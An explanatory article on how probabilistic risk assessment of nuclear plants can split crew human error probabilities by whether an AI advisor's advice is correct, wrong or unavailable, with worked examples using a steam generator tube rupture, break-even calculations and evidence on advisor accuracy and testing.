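# Modelling operator actions by whether AI advice is correct, wrong or unavailable

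## What is an operator-action model, and where does AI advice enter it?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment, is a standard way to estimate how often a hazardous plant, such as a nuclear power station, will have a serious accident. An analyst lists what can go wrong, works out how likely each sequence of failures is, and records where it leads. These sequences include human errors as well as failures of equipment such as pumps and valves. The operator-action model is the part of a PRA that covers human actions. It lists the actions that the control-room crew must take once something has gone wrong, and gives a probability that the crew will not take them, or will do something harmful.

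Those probabilities come from human reliability analysis (HRA). *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sorts human failures by when they happen. Some happen before a disturbance, such as a technician leaving a valve in the wrong position after a test. Others cause the disturbance, and the rest happen after it, when the crew has to respond. Advice in a control room is most likely to change this last group.

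### A tube rupture in the risk model

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows at high pressure through thousands of thin tubes inside the steam generators. Water on the outside of the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water pours into the steam side. In most other leaks, the lost water collects at the bottom of the containment building, where pumps can recirculate it. After a tube rupture, the water leaves through the steam system instead, and it can reach the atmosphere if a relief valve opens.

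The crew therefore has to find the generator with the broken tube and isolate it by closing the steam and feedwater valves that connect it to the rest of the plant. Then they cool the reactor and lower its pressure until the leak stops. In one standard simulator version of the accident, the leak runs at about 500 gallons (1,900 litres) a minute, and the crew has roughly three hours.

An event tree starts from the disturbance and branches at each later success or failure until it reaches an outcome. A much simplified tree for the tube rupture has five branching points:

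| Branching point | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | The chain reaction stops | The analyst moves to a separate, more severe tree |
| Feedwater to the intact generators | They carry away the remaining heat | The crew must cool the core another way |
| High-pressure injection | Pumps replace the lost water | The crew has much less time |
| Isolation of the damaged generator | The crew can bring the leak to a stop | Water keeps draining out of the plant |
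| Long-term cooling | The plant reaches a stable, cold state | The core overheats once the water supply runs out |

A fault tree runs the other way, from one failure back to its possible causes. In the fourth row, for example, the damaged generator stays connected if its steam valve sticks open, if its feedwater valve sticks open, or if both valves work but the crew never closes them. The third cause is a human failure event, which represents in the risk model either the crew failing to perform a required action or the crew taking a harmful one. It sits at the bottom of this fault tree, next to the stuck valves, and enters the arithmetic in the same way. Boring and Gertman note that an analyst can also place an operator failure higher up, as its own branching point in the event tree.

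From the two kinds of tree together, software extracts cut sets, which are combinations of failures that are enough to cause the undesired outcome. One cut set for core damage here would be:

- a tube ruptures,
- the crew fails to isolate the damaged generator,
- the long-term cooling pumps fail.

Another cut set has the same first and last lines but a stuck steam valve in the middle. If the members of a cut set are independent, the analyst multiplies their values to get its frequency. With invented round numbers, a rupture frequency of 2 × 10⁻³ a year, a crew failure probability of 10⁻² and a pump failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³ give 10⁻⁷ a year. If the crew's failure probability triples, so does the frequency of this cut set, while the frequency of the one with the stuck valve stays the same. An AI advisor can therefore change a plant's calculated risk by changing the crew's failure probability,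 without altering any pump or valve.

### The human error probability

That middle number is the human error probability (HEP), the probability of a human failure event in a stated situation. Different mistakes can lead to the same event. A crew can fail to isolate the generator because nobody noticed the radiation alarm, or because they mistook the accident for an ordinary leak, opened the wrong procedure, acted too slowly or turned the wrong switch. Only the result matters for the PRA, which is that the generator was still connected when time ran out. HRA methods often estimate the probabilities of failure in thinking and in acting separately, then add them. An advisor that recommends actions but doesn't take them mainly affects the probability of a thinking failure.

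An HEP depends heavily on the stated situation. The conditions that raise or lower it are called performance shaping factors, and they include training, the quality of the procedures, stress, the design of the displays and the time available. Many methods start from a basic value and multiply it up or down for each factor. Boring and Gertman's course works through an example from a different accident, the loss of the main feedwater supply, in which the crew may have to cool the core by injecting water and letting it out through relief valves. The fault tree gives the crew a probability of 6 × 10⁻³ of failing to start the injection. If the reactor has also failed to shut down, the probability of failing at nominally the same task is 4 × 10⁻², nearly seven times as high.

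Human failure events also divide into omissions and commissions. An error of omission is a failure to take a required action, such as never isolating the damaged generator. An error of commission is a well-meant but wrong action that leaves the plant worse off, such as isolating a healthy generator, which leaves the leak running and removes a good means of cooling. Boring and Gertman give the example of a crew that stops safety injection too early for fear of overfilling the pressuriser, the vessel that controls reactor pressure. Operators did this at Three Mile Island in 1979, while a relief valve was stuck open and its indicator light did not show the valve's true position.

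Errors of commission are hard to model because the list of wrong actions a crew might take has no obvious end. But if an advisor names generator A when the broken tube is in generator B, the analyst knows which wrong action to consider first.

### What an AI advisor does

Here, an advisor recommends a diagnosis or an action to the crew but does not carry it out. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) describes where AI could help. Bye writes from the Halden project, a long-running international programme of control-room research in Norway. AI could filter alarms, since a disturbance can set off far more than a crew can read. It could suggest what is wrong with the plant. It could also support the procedures, with partial to nearly full automation of the steps.

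In the tube rupture, a filter would move the radiation alarm on one steam line to the top of the list, a diagnosis system would name the damaged steam generator, and a procedure system would open the instructions for a tube rupture instead of those for an ordinary leak. A bad filter hides the alarm that matters, and the crew may never know there was advice to doubt, whereas a bad diagnosis is visible on the screen, where someone can compare it with the instruments.

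Automation that acts by itself differs from AI advice because nobody has to accept its output before the plant responds. Bye's example is a machine-learning controller in the chemical industry that held the level of a tank a conventional controller could not handle. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes how engineers at Purdue University adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. An analyst can treat a failure of such a controller much like an equipment failure, with the crew as a possible backup. An advisor's failure affects the plant only if a person acts on it or holds back because of it.

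Whether a tool counts as an advisor depends on its use as well as its design. Bye points out that a tool for searching old event reports raises few regulatory concerns while engineers use it at their desks. If the same tool is connected to the control room and gives operators advice during a disturbance, it needs the same treatment as any other advisor.

The central term in research on how people respond to such systems is automation bias, which means relying on automated output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes its two general forms, although the paper is about people who review safety documents, not control-room crews. In one, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert and they assume all is well. In the other, a person follows wrong guidance even though contrary evidence is available.

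Stein also calls these errors of omission and commission, but the terms do not match their PRA meanings. Suppose an advisor wrongly reports that there is no tube rupture, and the crew believes it and does nothing. This is an error of commission by Stein's definition because the crew followed wrong guidance, but an omission in the PRA because nobody isolated the generator. From here on, both terms have their PRA meanings.

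Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, warn in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear* that too little trust, like too much, can lead to errors or unnecessary interventions. A crew that ignores a correct diagnosis gets no benefit from it and may lose time arguing about it.

### How far advisors have come by late 2026

US nuclear plants have taken up AI quickly, mostly for office work. According to an IEEE Spectrum report relayed in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI for their operations during the year, and most accepted. The best-known product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon developed with industry bodies and launched across the fleet in August. It mainly helps plants navigate huge quantities of documents,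 according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report. AI could still serve as an advisor, since an advisor leaves the decision to someone else. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation from the industry's research institute EPRI, already lists "decision support" as an aim, alongside knowledge retrieval.

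Most tools closer to the control room are still being researched or tested. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has combined PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses equipment faults from live plant data, with a language model that explains the faults to operators. In the press release quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, the developers say that a layer of symbolic reasoning between the two restricts what the language model can produce, to eliminate invented answers. That should keep the explanation faithful to the diagnosis, but it would not help if the diagnosis were wrong, for example because a sensor had failed. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* describes a project by Nuclearn and GSE Solutions to bring AI to the simulators where operators train.

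Regulators are preparing for more use of AI. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they can generally accommodate AI, with some points to clarify. The agency's website now calls the same technology "super intelligence", a change that the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page attributes to an executive order of September 2026. Regulators and companies from several countries have also worked through a hypothetical AI system that monitors live plant data for anomalies. They concluded that explainability is not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that independent layers of protection remain fundamental, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*.

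As far as these accounts show, AI that tells a licensed crew which steam generator to isolate is not yet in routine use. There is less public evidence for process plants, and Bye's one example, the tank controller, is automation rather than advice.

### One number for three situations

Bye notes that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, whereas the failure rates that matter in nuclear process control are nearer one in a million. These figures alone do not show whether an advisor makes a plant safer. An advisor that is wrong 6% of the time does not make the crew fail 6% of the time, because some crews will catch the error and correct advice will sometimes prevent a failure that would have occurred without it. An HEP should therefore reflect what people do with the advice.

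Analysts usually estimate a conventional HEP on the assumption that the instruments work, the alarms mean what they usually mean, and the procedures fit the accident. Where one of these conditions clearly fails, they can define a second version of the event, as they have for the tube rupture. In a harder simulator version, a steam line breaks at the same moment and the radiation readings that would normally point to the damaged generator are missing. Failure to isolate that generator then counts as a separate human failure event.

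An advisor makes this a regular problem. Suppose the broken tube is in generator B. If the advisor shows B, the crew will probably isolate it sooner than they would unaided. If it shows A, they have to notice that the instruments disagree with the advice and then trust the instruments. If it shows nothing, they have to work unaided, perhaps after years of having help, so their chance of failing may differ from that of a crew that never had an advisor. A single HEP for all three cases is an average that depends on how often each case occurs.

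The alternative is to give each case its own HEP and weight each HEP by the probability of its case. Bye suspects that existing HRA methods can still describe the human side, since most modern ones start from the person rather than the technology. But an analyst who takes an HEP from one of these methods has to know whether it describes a crew with correct advice, wrong advice or none.

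## How does the three-way split work, and what does it change?

When the crew needs advice, the advice is correct, wrong or unavailable. These three cases have probabilities p_C, p_W and p_U, which add up to one. The crew's probabilities of failing at the task in each case are the conditional HEPs h_C, h_W and h_U.

The cases don't overlap and they leave nothing out, so every failure belongs to exactly one of them. The probability that the advice is wrong and the crew also fails is p_W × h_W, and the same goes for the other two. Adding the three products gives the overall probability of failure:

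HEP = p_C h_C + p_W h_W + p_U h_U

The three-way split applies the law of total probability, which holds for any advisor and any crew. An analyst who uses it can therefore make mistakes only in the numbers or in defining the cases.

In the event tree for the tube rupture, where B is again the damaged generator, the split adds a branching point just before the isolation step. The advisor shows B, A or nothing, and each branch then divides by whether the crew isolates B in time. This gives six end points, three of them failures. In the fault tree, the single event "crew fails to isolate the generator" becomes three pairs of events, such as "advice is wrong" together with "crew fails, given wrong advice". Each pair produces its own cut sets, so the analyst can see how much of the plant's risk arises when the advice is correct, wrong or unavailable.

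HRA already has a formula of this kind. ATHEANA is a method for finding the situations most likely to lead operators into error. Analysts following the NRC's user guide for it multiply the probability of each context by the probability of an unsafe act in that context, then add up the results. In one of the guide's examples, an operator has 30 minutes to close a valve from the roof of the turbine building. Snow or ice covers that roof for about a quarter of the year, so an icy roof is a context to consider separately. Analysts can treat correct, wrong and unavailable AI advice as separate contexts in the same way.

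*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the same arithmetic to breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. Its model has two branches, one for X-rays on which the software succeeds and one for those on which it fails. A model of a control room needs a third branch because the advisor can also be out of service.

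### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. According to *Report 5*, part of an online guide to AI in nuclear operations, there were no real ones from nuclear evaluations of AI as of April 2026. Suppose that a crew that has never had an advisor fails to isolate the generator 2% of the time, so the baseline HEP, h_0, is 0.02. With an advisor, the calculation might look like this:

| State of the advice | Probability | Crew's HEP | Product | Share of total |
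|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.00485 | 32% |
| Wrong | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01000 | 66% |
| Unavailable | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00030 | 2% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.01515 | 100% |

In 100,000 tube ruptures, crews would fail 2,000 times without the advisor and 1,515 times with it, a reduction of about a quarter. The advisor would give wrong advice in only 2,000 of the ruptures, but those would account for 1,000 of the 1,515 failures.

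The benefit is fragile. Keep p_U at 0.01 and let wrong advice replace correct advice. Each extra percentage point of wrong advice then adds about half a percentage point to the HEP, because it moves crews from a failure probability of 0.005 to one of 0.5. The HEP climbs back to 0.02 when

p_W = (h_0 − 0.99 h_C − 0.01 h_U) / (h_W − h_C) = 0.01475 / 0.495 ≈ 0.03

So the advisor helps if it is wrong 2% of the time and does harm if it is wrong 4% of the time. The break-even point between them depends heavily on how well crews catch errors. If crews failed only 20% of the time when the advice was wrong, the advisor could be wrong about 7.6% of the time before it did harm. If they failed 90% of the time, the limit would be about 1.6%.

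Whether the advisor is worth having also depends on how well the crew performs without it. If the unaided crew failed only 0.6% of the time and the other numbers stayed the same, the advisor would have to be wrong less than about 0.15% of the time to help, because there would be so few failures for it to prevent.

In this example, unavailable advice does far less harm than wrong advice. An advisor with the 94% accuracy that Bye mentions fails to give correct advice in 6% of cases. If it is wrong in 5% and unavailable in 1%, the HEP is 0.03, which is 1.5 times the HEP without an advisor. If it is unavailable in all 6%, the HEP is 0.0065, a third of the HEP without an advisor.

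An advisor that shows nothing when its confidence is low could therefore be much safer than one that always shows an answer. Each wrong answer withheld lowers that crew's chance of failing from 0.5 to 0.03, while each correct answer withheld raises it from 0.005 to 0.03. On these numbers, a designer could accept losing up to 18 correct answers for every wrong one withheld. I expect the real ratio to vary a lot between tasks, but it would have to be very different before withholding low-confidence answers became the worse option.

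### What a single average hides

Instead of splitting the HEP, an analyst could treat the advisor as one more performance shaping factor and multiply the baseline of 0.02 by about 0.76. The total would be right, but a very different advisor could produce the same total. Suppose it is never wrong and is unavailable 1% of the time, but crews fail 1.5% of the time even with correct advice, perhaps because the valves are slow to reach. That also comes to 0.01515. Better advice would do nothing for this plant, whereas in the base example it is one of the best investments available:

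| Change to the base example | New HEP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor is never unavailable (correct instead) | 0.0149 | 2% |
| Crews fail half as often with correct advice | 0.0127 | 16% |
| Advisor is wrong half as often (correct instead) | 0.0102 | 33% |
| Crews fail half as often with wrong advice | 0.0102 | 33% |

A plant would gain almost nothing from buying a backup server for the advisor. Training crews to catch wrong advice would help as much as halving the advisor's error rate, and may be cheaper.

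Strigini and colleagues express the value of a better tool as the difference between the two human failure probabilities, which here is h_W − h_C. If people do about equally well whether the tool is right or wrong, its accuracy hardly matters. Their example uses invented but realistic values and divides X-rays into easy and difficult ones. On easy X-rays, readers miss a cancer 18% of the time when the software fails and 14% when it succeeds. On difficult ones, the figures are 90% and 40%. Improving the software on difficult X-rays helps more, even though nine in ten X-rays are easy. Making it fail a tenth as often on difficult X-rays lowers the overall miss rate from 18.9% to 17.1%, while the same improvement on easy ones lowers it only to 18.7%.

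Even if the advisor were always available and always correct, the crew would still fail with probability h_C, which is 0.005 in the base example. Reducing the failure probability further would require changing something other than the advisor, such as the controls or the training.

Each of these comparisons changes one number and holds the others fixed, but people's behavior may not stay fixed. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers might become less attentive as the software improves. In the base example, halving the rate of wrong advice would gain almost nothing if crews became so trusting that they failed every time the advice was wrong.

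### Following wrong advice, and rejecting it

The largest term in the example rests on h_W, and a bare 0.5 gives a trainer or designer little to work with. It helps to ask first whether the crew follows the wrong advice, and then what happens next. *PSA Integration*, another page of the online guide, sets out a scheme with four outcomes:

| Advice | Crew follows it | Crew overrides it |
|---|---|---|
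| Correct | Success | Potential error |
| Incorrect | Potential error | Success |

The scheme has no category for missing advice, but one is easy to add. The bottom right cell, where the crew rejects wrong advice, is a more serious problem. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one only when there are two possible answers. A crew that rejects wrong advice to isolate generator A still has to work out which generator is leaking, in a plant that may have four, and then isolate it. It has also lost time on the advice.

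Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, give an example of how much that lost time can matter. A person working alone is right 60% of the time, and a decision aid is right 70%. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, without being able to tell good from bad. This leaves less time to solve the remaining problems, so the person's accuracy on them falls to 40%. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is worse than either the person or the aid alone.

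For the plant, let f be the probability that the crew follows wrong advice, g the probability that it then fails, and r the probability that it fails after rejecting the advice. Then

h_W = f × g + (1 − f) × r

The 0.5 in the base example could come from f = 0.5, g = 0.9 and r = 0.1. Half the crews follow the wrong advice, and one in ten of those notices in time and recovers. One in ten of the crews that reject the advice still fails, which is five times the failure rate of crews that never had an advisor.

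Recovery after following wrong advice is hard for two reasons that the NRC's guide gives for errors in general. Operators find it difficult to let go of a first impression of the situation, and they may put off a correction that has drawbacks of its own. A crew that has isolated A would have to admit the mistake, reopen A and start again on B.

With these values, counting every rejection as a success, as the four-outcome scheme does, would lower h_W only from 0.5 to 0.45. This underestimate grows as crews get better at spotting wrong advice. If only 10% of crews followed wrong advice, h_W would be 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, but the four-outcome scheme would give only 0.09.

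The top left cell of the table needs a similar correction, because a crew can follow correct advice too slowly or turn the wrong switch. A well-studied case in aviation is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS), which shows pilots an instruction to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves. Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, simulated the system's effect with different kinds of pilot response. With the standard response, the risk of collision was 9.0% of the risk without the system. When all pilots responded, but slowly and weakly, it was 63.3%.

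So h_C can itself be split by whether crews follow the correct advice. Suppose they override it 3% of the time, and fail 10% of the time when they override it and 0.2% when they follow it. Then h_C is 0.03 × 0.1 + 0.97 × 0.002, or about 0.005, as in the base example. More than half of the failures under correct advice would come from the few cases where crews rejected it.

This matters for training because the obvious way to make crews follow wrong advice less often is to make them more sceptical of all advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people use advice with two separate quantities, their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and their reluctance to take any advice. Suppose a training course cuts the share of crews that follow wrong advice from 50% to 30%. If it does this by making crews more reluctant to take any advice, they will also override more of the correct advice,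 which is almost fifty times as common as wrong advice. If the share of correct advice they override rises from 3% to more than about 6.4%, the course will have raised the HEP.

Better discrimination between correct and wrong advice does not have this drawback. When Lehner and colleagues had their imagined person accept 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, combined accuracy rose from 55% to 66%. But discrimination may be difficult to improve. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. More detailed displays led them to accept more advice but did not help them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

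An analyst estimating f from an experiment also has to check what the experimenters counted. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct initial decision to match wrong advice. This excludes people who were already wrong and agreed with the advice, since nobody can tell whether they relied on it. They still count toward the HEP, because the generator stays connected either way. Using the over-reliance rate as f would therefore make h_W too low if crews often make the advisor's mistake unaided.

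### When wrong advice leads to a different accident

A crew that does nothing leaves the plant in a different condition from a crew that isolates the wrong generator, but so far every failure has had the same consequence. The NRC's guide suggests modelling unsafe acts separately when they would make the accident develop differently. One of its examples is an operator wrongly stopping a pump. The pump may restart on a new automatic signal if the operator only turns the switch to "off", but if the operator locks the switch out, the pump stays off until someone unlocks it.

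ACAS is an advisor that can cause accidents as well as fail to prevent them. Arino and colleagues estimated that, with about 63% of aircraft equipped, the system cut the risk of collision in European airspace to 29.9% of what it would otherwise have been. Of those 29.9 points, 4.5 were collisions that would not have happened without the system. In simulations with ideal pilots and only one of the two aircraft equipped, the remaining risk was 22.9%, and induced collisions made up 13.7 points of it. EUROCONTROL's later *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) put the safety gain of a newer version over its predecessor at 16% to 24% when pilots follow the advice, and about 47% when one pilot does not.

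The aviation analysts could add induced collisions to the rest because the outcome is the same, but in a plant, the induced failure may be worse than the one the advisor was meant to prevent. In the tube rupture cut set, the rupture frequency is 2 × 10⁻³ a year and the probability that long-term cooling fails afterwards is 5 × 10⁻³. Without the advisor, an HEP of 0.02 gives a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. With the advisor, if all failures have the same consequences, an HEP of 0.01515 gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

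But in 0.009 of all cases (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9), the crew fails because it followed wrong advice. Suppose the crew has isolated a healthy generator while the damaged one keeps leaking, and this makes a later loss of cooling ten times as likely. Those cases then contribute 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency, which rises to about 9.6 × 10⁻⁷. Core damage is therefore nearly five times as frequent with the advisor, even though the HEP is a quarter lower.

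The factor of ten is invented, and the comparison assumes that unaided crews never isolate the wrong generator. But on these numbers, the advisor stops reducing the frequency of core damage once a loss of cooling is about 1.5 times as likely after isolating the wrong generator as after isolating none. An analyst who suspects a difference of that size has to give the wrong action its own path through the event tree, because no value of the combined HEP can represent it.

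## What counts as correct, wrong or unavailable advice, and how likely is each?

The worked example assumed that the advice is wrong 2% of the time and unavailable 1% of the time. To replace those invented figures with measured ones, an analyst has to assign each possible output to a branch, and the right branch depends on the action in the risk model. Advice is correct if a crew that followed it in time would achieve the action's purpose, which in the tube rupture is to isolate generator B. It is wrong if a crew could follow it and still not achieve that purpose. It is unavailable if the crew has nothing to follow and knows it.

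The same output can therefore belong to different branches for different actions. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (Aseeri, 2026) describes SCOPE, a program that recognises four kinds of accident from simulated reactor data. Aseeri put tube ruptures in loops A and B into one category because emergency procedures depend more on the kind of accident than on its exact location. If SCOPE reports a tube rupture, the crew has correct advice for choosing a procedure but no advice on which generator to isolate.

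### Hard cases

| Output | Branch |
|---|---|
| Right advice that comes too late to use | Unavailable, or wrong if the screen showed a wrong answer in the meantime |
| Ranked list with the right answer second | Wrong, unless the crew must check every item before acting |
| Right diagnosis with a wrong action | Wrong |
| Sound recommendation containing a false statement | Correct for this action |
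| Silence when a warning was due | Wrong |
| Visible refusal to answer | Unavailable |

Advice comes too late if the crew no longer has time to carry it out. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026), language models running on local hardware typically took between 45 and 250 seconds to diagnose a displaced weight in a simulated underwater vehicle. A four-minute delay would use up most of a five-minute window, but it hardly matters when a crew has three hours.

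Early answers can also be less accurate. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) cites a program by Ateya and Salman that was right in 97.1% of simulated accidents within 100 seconds and in 99.88% by the end. Its error rate at 100 seconds was thus about 24 times its final one. p_W depends on the error rate at the time when the crew would act.

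For ranked lists, the choice of rule can make p_W several times larger. The strongest model that Halba and colleagues tested put the true cause among its top three in 85% to 90% of trials, but ranked it first in only 43% to 75%, depending on how much guidance the prompt gave. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a display that shows only the top diagnosis until an operator selects it to see the other candidates. Following the advice on such a display means following the top diagnosis, so advice that ranks the true cause second should count as wrong.

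Published accuracies sometimes use a more generous rule. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) reports a score that counts an episode as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right. Accuracy is consistently lower when only the final diagnosis counts.

An advisor can also diagnose a fault correctly but recommend a bad action. In an example from *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advisors, a model recognises that a chemical reactor has lost cooling but recommends a step that relies on a suspect flow measurement. Halba and colleagues scored diagnoses and decisions separately and found no apparent link between them. When a large fault occurred during the descent, their strongest model correctly advised aborting the mission in only 33% of trials. A weaker model, which usually missed the cause,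 advised aborting every time, which was correct for every large fault but wrong for every small one. If an advisor recommends actions, the analyst needs the error rate of those recommendations.

Suppose the advisor recommends isolating B but misquotes a radiation reading as the reason. The advice to isolate B is still correct, but a crew that spots the false reading may reject it, which raises h_C. A crew that believes the reading may also use it in a later decision, where the reading could count as wrong advice. *Human Reliability Analysis*, another page of the online guide to AI in nuclear operations, lists accepting an invented statement as a separate human failure event. The three-way split needs that extra event only if the false belief changes what the crew does.

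ADMITBench treats advice to hold, verify or escalate as potentially sound when the evidence is incomplete. That is reasonable for judging an advisor, but a risk model needs a stricter rule. A crew that follows advice to hold has still not isolated the leaking generator, so the advice counts as wrong unless the suggested check leads the crew to isolate that generator in time.

### Silent failure

If the advisor's server stops and the screen goes blank with a fault message, the crew knows to work unaided. But if the screen freezes while showing "no tube rupture", a crew that relies on it will do nothing. An advisor that only issues warnings is worse still, because it looks the same when it has failed as when it has nothing to report. Stein points out that people treat silence as evidence even when it reflects only the limits of what a system can detect.

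Announced failures therefore belong in p_U and silent ones in p_W. A crew may eventually notice a frozen screen, but the analyst can treat that as recovery from wrong advice, which lowers h_W.

An advisor can also be silent while working as designed. Ohemeng and Sheldon tested a statistical detector that flagged 96.6% of readings taken during simulated accidents. When they simulated an attacker shifting sensor values by half a standard deviation, it flagged 1.5% of readings, about the same as its false-alarm rate on normal data. A crew therefore could not treat its silence as evidence that the sensors were sound.

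A broken cable can count as either wrong or unavailable advice, depending on whether the display shows that the advisor has stopped. Suppose that half of the wrong advice in the worked example comes from silent failures, and the plant adds a light that shows when the advisor has stopped. One percentage point then moves from p_W to p_U, and the HEP falls by almost a third, from 0.01515 to 0.01045, even though the advisor is no more accurate or reliable than before.

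### Measured accuracy

Most of the evidence on accident diagnosis comes from simulators. *Optimization and range expansion of IRIS reactor accident diagnosis model* (Bai and Peng, 2025) tested a neural network on simulated data from a small reactor design. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* (Stefenon and Yow, 2026) used a simulator of a generic two-loop pressurised water reactor and included false sensor readings.

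| Study | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and Peng | Errors in the readings and in the accident's start time | 96.8% correct |
| Bai and Peng | Readings with up to 5% noise | 96.1% correct |
| Stefenon and Yow | 50 repeated trials, some data with false sensor readings | Over 96% correct on average |
| Aseeri | 143 accidents of four known kinds | 95.2% correct on average |
| Ohemeng and Sheldon | 17 kinds of accident, detection only | 96.6% of readings flagged |

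If the error rates for diagnosis carried over to the worked example, and the advisor always gave an answer, p_W would be between 3% and 5%. That is above the break-even point of about 3%, so the advisor would do slight harm. For the program by Ateya and Salman, p_W would be just below that point at 100 seconds and well below it by the end of the accident.

All these figures depend on which accidents the developers included. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, explain that an ordinary classifier has to give an unfamiliar accident one of the labels it was trained on, often with near-total confidence. SCOPE can instead reject an accident as unknown. It rejected almost all accidents of four of the five unfamiliar kinds with enough data, but only 8.8% of moderator dilutions, in which the boron that damps the nuclear reaction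 is gradually diluted. When Aseeri left steam-line breaks out of the training data, SCOPE rejected 36% of them.

There is less evidence about language models in nuclear plants. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used 14 past exams on reactor fundamentals to test a model small enough to run on one workstation. It answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. With extra training and a searchable set of handbooks, it answered about 80% correctly and passed eight. The exams contain no emergency procedures, so the scores measure background knowledge and cannot be used as a source for p_W.

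### Accuracy at the moment of need

In the formula, p_W is the probability of wrong advice given that the accident has happened and the crew needs to act. An advisor that handles 10,000 queries a year, ten of them during real disturbances, could be wrong in all ten and still be 99.9% accurate overall.

An average can mislead even when every query concerns a fault. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a detector for rocket engines that was 83% accurate overall but missed 31% of faults. The average was higher because the detector raised false alarms in only 3% of fault-free cases. In Ohemeng and Sheldon's test, the 96.6% average included load rejection, a sudden loss of electrical demand, for which the detector flagged only 70.6% of readings. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026)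 notes that developers of AI models that predict the course of severe accidents mostly report overall accuracy and rarely show for which scenarios the predictions hold. An analyst needs a separate figure for each accident in the risk model because p_W can vary with the plant state.

### How many tests are enough?

If an advisor gives wrong advice with probability p_W, the chance that it passes n independent tests without an error is (1 − p_W)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p_W is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n (the rule of three). After 300 tests without an error, the bound is therefore about 1%. A single error in those 300 tests raises it to about 1.6%.

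In the worked example, the break-even point is about 3%, so 100 clean tests would be enough to show that the advisor is probably not harmful. For the better crew, which failed 0.6% of the time unaided, the break-even point is 0.15% and the advisor would need 2,000 clean tests. Showing an error rate of one in a million, the order of reliability that Bye mentions for nuclear process control, would take three million.

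The tests also have to be independent, and they are easy to overcount. Kim and colleagues' networks correctly classified every test case of the accidents they were trained on. About 70 of those cases were tube ruptures, which would put the upper bound near 4% if they were independent. But the cases were overlapping five-minute stretches of data, apparently from only 15 simulated ruptures (five break sizes in each of three loops). Counting ruptures instead gives a bound of about 18%. Even that is probably too low, because Kim and colleagues divided the stretches, not the ruptures, between training and testing, so the training data probably contained other stretches of the same ruptures.

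Aseeri avoided this by keeping each simulated accident whole. But with 143 test accidents, even a perfect score would put the bound at about 2%. Repeating a scenario doesn't help much either. Bye notes that conventional machine-learning programs can, to a certain extent, be validated to give the same output for the same input, whereas language models may not. Running one scenario ten times shows how much a language model's answers vary, but doesn't test it on any new scenarios.

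Test scenarios are representative only if they resemble a random draw from the accidents that the risk model covers, with the same mix of break sizes, power levels, failed sensors and earlier crew actions. Aseeri lists several ways in which simulator tests fall short of this, including near-duplicate runs, sensor drift, plant ageing and operators whose actions change the course of the accident. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes an advisor for chemical plants, gives another. In one of its tests, the software tries out proposed actions on an exact copy of the simulated plant, which includes conditions that no real advisor could know.

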